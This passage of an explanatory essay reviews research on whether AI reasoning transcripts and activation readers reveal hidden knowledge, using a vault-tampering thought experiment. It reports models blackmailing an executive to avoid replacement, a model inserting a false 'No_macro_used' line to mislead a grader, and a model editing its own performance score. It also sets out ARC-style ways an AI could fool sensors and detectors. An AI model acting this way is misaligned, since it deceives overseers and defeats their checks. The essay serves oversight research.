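In their December 2025 paper, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a transcript may omit an influence without misrepresenting the model's reasoning, even when the model needs the transcript. Like Barez and colleagues, they accept that prose must leave out some of a model's computation. They call a transcript unfaithful if it doesn't match the reasoning that produced the answer, and incomplete if it matches but covers only part of that reasoning. A test that only checks whether a transcript mentions a hint can't distinguish unfaithful transcripts from incomplete ones.

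The researchers first reproduced the usual result. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the transcripts that led to a hinted answer failed to mention the hint. They then generated 128 transcripts for each question, kept those that reached the hinted answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of k transcripts would mention the hint. More attempts should produce a mention if the model leaves the hint out only for brevity, but not if it never mentions the hint.

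When the hint was the professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. The other two did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was in the metadata or in black squares that marked an answer, more attempts made little difference for any of the three models. More attempts helped a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, with all three kinds of hint.

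Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as evidence of incompleteness, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Suppose each transcript has an independent 5% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 will do so is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

Any rate above zero produces a rising curve, whether the model is summarising its reasoning or only occasionally giving an accurate account of it. The flat curves for the other hints could reflect rates near zero. The measure does suggest that reading several transcripts of the same task may reveal an influence that one transcript omits. In this example, an overseer who reads only one has a 95% chance of missing it.

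Their better evidence is the indirect effect they measured, in which transcripts that never mention a hint still carry part of its influence. Macar and colleagues found the same effect when they moved such transcripts into prompts without the hint, and they call it "nudged reasoning". If the transcript had only justified an answer that was already fixed, the model might have corrected the flaw once the hint was gone. Instead it continued from the earlier sentences without correcting them, which suggests that they were genuine but biased reasoning. A monitor looking for a single lie would not find one, because the bias is spread over many sentences.

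Transcripts can also mention factors that had little influence on the model's decision. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models that faced replacement often blackmailed an executive. Some transcripts contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences and any similar ones that followed had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, which suggests that the stated motive did little to drive the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. These results support Zaman and Srivastava's warning that rewarding models for mentioning hints could teach them to mention hints without making their transcripts more accurate in general.

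The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete transcripts matters to someone who wants to understand or improve a model's reasoning, because an incomplete transcript can still show which steps led to the answer. It matters less to the SmartVault's owner. The three sentences about relay 7 could be a faithful but incomplete account of how the predictor reached its forecast, and the omission would still leave her believing that the diamond was in the room.

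### Facts the experimenter doesn't have

In all the tests of articulation described here, the researchers knew which factor they were testing before they began. They wrote the professor's opinion, chose the names on the résumés, or deleted the patient's sex from the record. Knowing the factor let them measure its effect and look for it in the transcripts. Duzan and Stickland's monitor received a description of the remark about the airline and still missed most of the switches. A monitor that wasn't told which detail mattered would presumably do worse.

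*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin and others, 2026) looks for biases that models don't mention in decision tasks, which may help when nobody has a particular bias in mind. Duzan and Stickland also point to work by Betley and others (2026), in which the unmentioned influence came from a model's own values rather than from anything added to the prompt. This is closer to the owner's problem, though it involves a preference and not a fact about her vault.

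None of these experiments tests a fact that is in the model's weights but unknown to the experimenter. The prompt doesn't say what relay 7 does, so the owner can't delete that fact from it to calculate R. She can't calculate an articulation rate either, because neither she nor her judge knows which sentence to look for.

Models may not mention remembered facts at the same rates as planted hints. A model might write down a remembered fact more often than a hint, because writing can help it recall related facts. It might also write the fact down less often, because it may be able to retrieve and use the fact in a single forward pass without mentioning it. We can't tell from the hint experiments which prediction is right.

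The owner could still use part of the method. If she deletes action 3 from the plan and runs the predictor again, the live camera stays connected to her monitor, and the forecast shows the thief leaving with the diamond. She would discover the theft without learning what relay 7 does. This works because a single action hides the theft. In a plan with thousands of interdependent actions, deleting almost any of them could change the forecast for reasons unrelated to the theft, and the action that hides the theft might have a backup. Even when the method works, her evidence comes from comparing two forecasts, which she could do without reading the transcript.

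## Getting at unwritten knowledge by questions and by reading activations

Instead of hoping that the transcript will mention the recording, the owner can ask the predictor, "Is the camera showing the room?"

### Asking a direct question

A transcript can leave out the recording and still be true. A yes-or-no question about whether the picture is live prevents this omission, because the predictor must answer yes, answer no, or visibly fail to answer. If it knows about the recording and says the picture is live, it has made a false statement, which standards of truthfulness do cover. The owner can ask the question without knowing anything about relay 7.

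She needs to word the question carefully. Opening relay 7 leaves the camera running and pointed at the pedestal, so the answer "yes, the camera is showing the room" is arguably true even though the monitor is playing last night's footage. "Will the diamond be in the room when this plan ends?" is harder to answer misleadingly because it asks about the diamond, not the equipment.

Asking also gives the predictor another chance to think. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a model answering a follow-up question may put together clues it hadn't combined before. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what the model was thinking earlier, but it helps the owner, who learns about the theft even if the predictor first connects relay 7 with the recorder when she asks. Their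 other reservation, that asking relies on the model to answer honestly, matters more to her.

If the answer comes from a human simulator, it will be yes, because that is what a person would believe after watching a steady picture of a diamond. Rephrasing the question or insisting on the truth won't help, because the simulated person would sincerely give the same answer every time.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

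Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse this problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes stand for events, an agent's decisions and its rewards. Arrows show what affects what, and the arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the reports don't include it. The developers can't check an answer about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. People can also fail to know something when they have the same data as the AI. A drone might send its laser range readings to an operator who sees only a cloud of points, while the AI can infer the shapes of the objects.

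Truthfulness again means giving an answer that is true, while honesty here means giving one's best guess. If Y is the true value of whatever the question is about, D the agent's answer and o the information it has, then:

honest: D = the value y with the highest P(Y = y | o) according to the agent's own beliefs

The agent has to name a value, but even an honest answer can be uninformative. A predictor that gives the diamond a 51% chance of being in the room would honestly answer yes, so the owner should ask for a probability.

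Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't see what the agent believes, but they can sometimes reward true answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding true answers can also reward honesty, provided the feedback is correct. In suitable environments, if the agent has enough information to work out the answer, its best guess is always right once its capability passes a certain level. Its honest answers are then exactly the true ones.

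Correct training labels don't settle how an AI will answer outside training. Suppose an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. It could learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would say. Either would earn full marks in training, but the two reports would differ if the AI noticed a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that does the second an evaluation simulator, which extends the idea of a human simulator to any system that marks answers.

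They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method does not favor some agents that perform optimally over others.

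The title claims more than the second theorem establishes. The theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong agent. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though nobody knows whether they favour the honest one. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty based only on feedback about behaviour, but it leaves open methods that also use what is happening inside the model. The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't cover a predictor with no concept that matches "the diamond is in the room".

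### Four ways to read activations

A linear probe is the simplest way to look inside. It takes the list of activations h at one layer and one position in the text, and outputs a single score:

score = w · h + b

Researchers fit the numbers w and b to examples with known answers, such as plans for which the owner knows whether the diamond stayed. In *Inside-Out*, probes of this kind ranked the correct answers highly even when the models never gave them. Since a probe only computes a weighted sum, it has little capacity to produce an answer that isn't already in the activations. But it may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and it can predict only the property for which its training examples were labeled.

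The logit lens, which turned GPT-2's activations at "Iron Man" into words such as "Ultron", needs no labels. It decodes every layer as if all layers represented information in the same way, so the words it returns for early layers are often meaningless.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features, similar to the "Texas" features in the Dallas trace:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

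Each f is a feature from a large learned dictionary, and each a is that feature's strength. A person or another model labels the features, for example as "video recordings". The dictionary may have no feature for what the owner needs, such as a monitor that is no longer connected to its camera, and the labels can be too broad to be useful.

The fourth approach is to train a language model to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles*. In their example, a model gives hints about the word "tree" without using it, and answers from the trained model, called an oracle, identify both the word and the first model's goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked about a model's response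 to a question on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed don't need a question. One model describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the difference between the two:

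error = ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for this stage. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. However, the descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The method takes too much computation to apply to every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the owner would have to choose which parts to examine.

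### Models trained to keep a secret

To compare such methods, researchers need models whose hidden knowledge they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it.

| Family | Starting model | Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | "gold", "moon" or "flag" | gives hints about the word |
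| Side constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | follows the instruction |
| User gender | Gemma 2 9B | whether the user is male or female | gives advice that suits the user's gender |

The training data for Taboo never contained the secret word, and the data for the third family never stated the user's gender. Both families had to infer these facts, much as GPT-3.5 had inferred the identity of City 50337. In tests, all three families used their secrets about as well as the original models did when told the information.

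A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the output of one method at a time. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored the guesses at the instruction by how similar they were in meaning to the real one.

Some methods used only text. The auditor could ask trick questions, show the model many examples of assistants revealing secrets, or increase the randomness of its replies. The auditor could also use prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Or the auditor could have the model write the *user's* next message after the assistant had refused to answer, since the secrecy training applied mainly to the assistant's messages.

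The other methods used the model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor words from the logit lens, words whose representations resembled the model's activations, or features from a sparse autoencoder. They also added random noise to the activations, hoping to disrupt the concealment.

On direct questions, prefilling and writing the user's message both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the side constraint and the user's gender. On Taboo, nearly everything failed. In preliminary tests of ten prefill openings, success on gender ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the wording, where guessing would get about 50%. All ten scored at least 98% on the side constraint and 0% on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the Taboo result to training that strongly suppressed one English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

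The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder also improved the auditor's guesses outside Taboo, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a direct question without recalling its secret, so the secret may not be in its activations at that point. On ordinary requests, where the models were using what they knew, both methods helped in most settings. The owner should therefore read the predictor's activations while it works out the forecast, not only while it answers her question. Noise, extra randomness and the many examples helped little.

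Planted secrets like these differ from knowledge a model acquires in ordinary training. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. Those models' activations were biased towards the secret whatever the topic, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good on Taboo. Adding ten times as many unrelated examples reduced the bias. They warn that a secret that emerges over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to find.

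A plain question might be enough to learn what relay 7 does, because this is ordinary knowledge and nobody has trained the predictor to deny it. But if the answer comes from a human simulator, prefilling is unlikely to help, because it works by getting past refusals and the simulator doesn't refuse. If the owner starts the reply with "The tampering in this plan is", the predictor may describe tampering even if there is none, so she would have to try the same opening on plans she knows are clean.

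### Internal signs that the text left out

Models that nobody trained to keep a secret also show signs of unwritten knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations presented the line as a trick to mislead one. A careful reader of the code could have caught the false line, but the activations also suggested its purpose.

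The same researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of its descriptions suggested a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, no response stated the suspicion. The rate in real coding sessions was 4%.

Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the readings changed too. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the count. Pushing the activations towards the idea of a test raised it, and pushing them away lowered it. The owner could similarly connect relay 7 to a backup battery, tell the predictor, and check whether the recording disappears from the description. Such evidence shows only that a reading moves in the right direction. On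 one evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed the suspicion *less* often than the model's own text did.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces an improved logit lens. The Jacobian lens looks for words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

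J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in h)

Multiplying h by the matrix J translates it into the form the final layer uses, and the usual conversion then gives a list of words. In about the first third of the layers, the lists are still mostly noise. Each entry is also a single token, so the basic method can miss ideas that take several tokens to express.

One of its examples comes close to sensor tampering. Asked to improve a system's performance score, Opus 4.6 instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens returned "realistic" while the model was deciding to make the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. In the earlier case in which Opus 4.5 ignored invented news about Anthropic's interpretability team, the lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud" partway through the news, which suggests that the model had recognised it as planted.

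The researchers also tested whether such representations affect behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, they removed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's representations of the scenario as fake had therefore affected its behaviour, which a list of words alone could not have shown.

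A list of words still needs interpreting. "Fake" referred to a staged scenario in the blackmail case, to planted search results in the news case, and to a bug the model had made up in a third. If the word appeared when the predictor read "opens relay 7", the owner wouldn't know whether it referred to the picture, the diamond or the whole exercise.

Two methods of reading activations can also give different impressions of the same behaviour. In a test with a rigged tool, Opus 4.6 correctly reported the answer to a sum as 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only as it wrote the answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. In what appears to be the same test, the Jacobian lens's word list included "hiding" before the tool had returned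 anything, probably because the prompt had described the tool's output as private. An auditor who saw only that list might have suspected that the model planned to deceive.

Anthropic's researchers don't claim that the lens reveals all strategic thinking. A model can do sufficiently automatic work without the representations the lens reveals, and well-practised misbehaviour might not need them either. Recalling what a relay does could be just as automatic.

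### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), the early Redwood Research work on sensor tampering, turned the SmartVault into thousands of short computer programs. Each program begins with a diamond in a list called the vault. A protector and a robber then run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond".

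In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves behind a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already replaced the functions that report the vault's shine and contents, so all three measurements look right. The researchers can find out what really happened by running the program and checking the list.

They trained a small model to predict the measurements and tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. The training set had 5,000 simple programs in which tampering was impossible and 20,000 others without labels showing whether the diamond was there. In 10% of those 20,000, every measurement was positive although the diamond was gone. The detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

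One method used programs in which the measurements disagreed, such as when the hardness was right but the shine was wrong. A disagreement shows that something has interfered with the vault or its sensors, so a probe can learn what interference looks like without anyone labelling it. This and three other methods beat the simple baselines on the vault. The paper is inconsistent about whether any of them came close to a detector trained on the true answers. None did according to its results section, but four did according to its summary table.

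The methods did less well on the other datasets. One consisted of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. The simple baselines did better than the probes on a dataset of faulty functions that pass their tests. Friedl and colleagues were still asking for more benchmarks of this kind in 2026. The Opus 4.6 case shows that a working model can tamper with a measurement without a researcher scripting it, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

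Learning from failed tampering also has a theoretical weakness, which the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* illustrates with an extreme case. Suppose an AI first calculates a short fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the AI's power if the AI departs from them. Any small change to the plan would then prevent the tampering altogether, so a detector would have no visible near miss to learn from. Relay 7 is an easier case, because a recorder that played footage with a visible jump would give the detector a useful example.

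### Extra sensors and experiments

The owner can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the predictor's answers or internal representations. A guard could hold a card with a random number in front of the camera. Last night's recording can't show that number, so the owner would discover the problem if the number didn't appear on the monitor. A second camera on its own cable might also show the thief.

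These are good checks against a simple recorder, but ARC gives counterexamples for more capable systems. Suppose the owner keeps some sensors out of the predictor's training and shows their readings only to the people who label the answers. A human simulator could learn to predict those readings too, and then give the answers that a person who had seen all of them would give. It might find the sensors by observation or guess their positions from the owner's past choices.

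She could instead train a model to predict what a sensor would show from its description, then use it to predict the readings of sensors she never installed. But all the training examples would come from real sensors, so the model might treat the description of an uninstalled one as something odd that someone had typed, rather than predict what that sensor would show. Even a correct prediction might not help, because the AI might have tampered with that sensor too if she had installed it.

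Experiments run after the plan has finished face a similar problem, because the AI may control the instruments that record them. If an AI designs the experiment, it may also produce alarming results through new tampering, even in a room where nothing was wrong. The owner might try to allow for this by assuming that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than carrying out new tampering.

ARC shows how that assumption could fail. Suppose that tampering which takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so it rightly looks suspicious. An attempt of 3,100 steps would take 300 to undo, so it would look less suspicious than an untouched room, where 200 steps of new tampering are enough to produce an alarming result.

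ARC claims that such failures are possible, not that they are likely. The owner should use the card because it is cheap and would expose relay 7, but it would not expose a system that could insert the card into old footage.

### A reader of activations is also a reporter

A probe or an activation oracle, like the reporter, turns the predictor's internal state into an answer about the vault, so the same two possibilities arise.

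Suppose the owner trains a probe on plans she fully understands. In all of them, the diamond is in the room whenever the monitor shows it. The predictor's activations must contain information about the picture, because its task is to predict the picture, and they may also contain information about the diamond. A probe that tracks either one will fit her labels perfectly. When relay 7 opens, a probe that tracks the diamond gives a low score, as a direct translator would, while one that tracks the picture gives a high score, as the human simulator would.

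Activation oracles can fail in a similar way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. An oracle that did this for "The image will then be steady" could reach the owner's conclusion that the picture is live. If the oracle were a copy of the predictor, its own weights might contain what relay 7 does, so it could answer correctly without showing that the predictor had used the fact. When the answer can be worked out from the text, reconstruction can score as well as a genuine reading, which makes oracles hard to evaluate.

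Natural language autoencoders are less exposed, because their main training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than answers that people approve of. Before that, though, the describing model learns to imitate guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages of text and writes what a language model would probably be thinking at the end of each. The main training should correct a guess where a better description would help rebuild the activation, but mentioning a fact that accounts for only a small part of the activation helps little. The reconstruction still misses 20–40% of the variation, so the description could leave out the recording, just as the transcript did.

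To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, the owner needs cases where she would be wrong and someone else knows the truth. The vault's builder could design plans with tampering that she can't spot. She would train several readers on her labels for simple plans, then compare their answers on the builder's plans with the builder's records. A reader that made her mistakes would be simulating her. But a reader that simulated the builder would also pass this test, and it could still fail on tampering that the builder didn't understand.

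Another test is to alter the activations. Suppose a reader identifies a pattern that supposedly means "the diamond is gone". The owner adds this pattern to the activations in two plans that both leave the diamond in place, one with a live camera and one with a recorder that she knows about. The diamond should disappear from the live camera's forecast whether the pattern represents the diamond or the picture. It should also disappear from the recorder's forecast if the pattern represents the picture, but remain there if the pattern represents the diamond, because the recorder plays the same footage whether or not the diamond is gone.

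Such interventions are still imprecise. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme and altered the activations to match, the rhyme changed only about half the time. A failed test might mean only that the intervention was too crude. A successful test would be good evidence about recorders like the one the owner tested, but the pattern might stop tracking the diamond under a kind of tampering that nobody thought to test.
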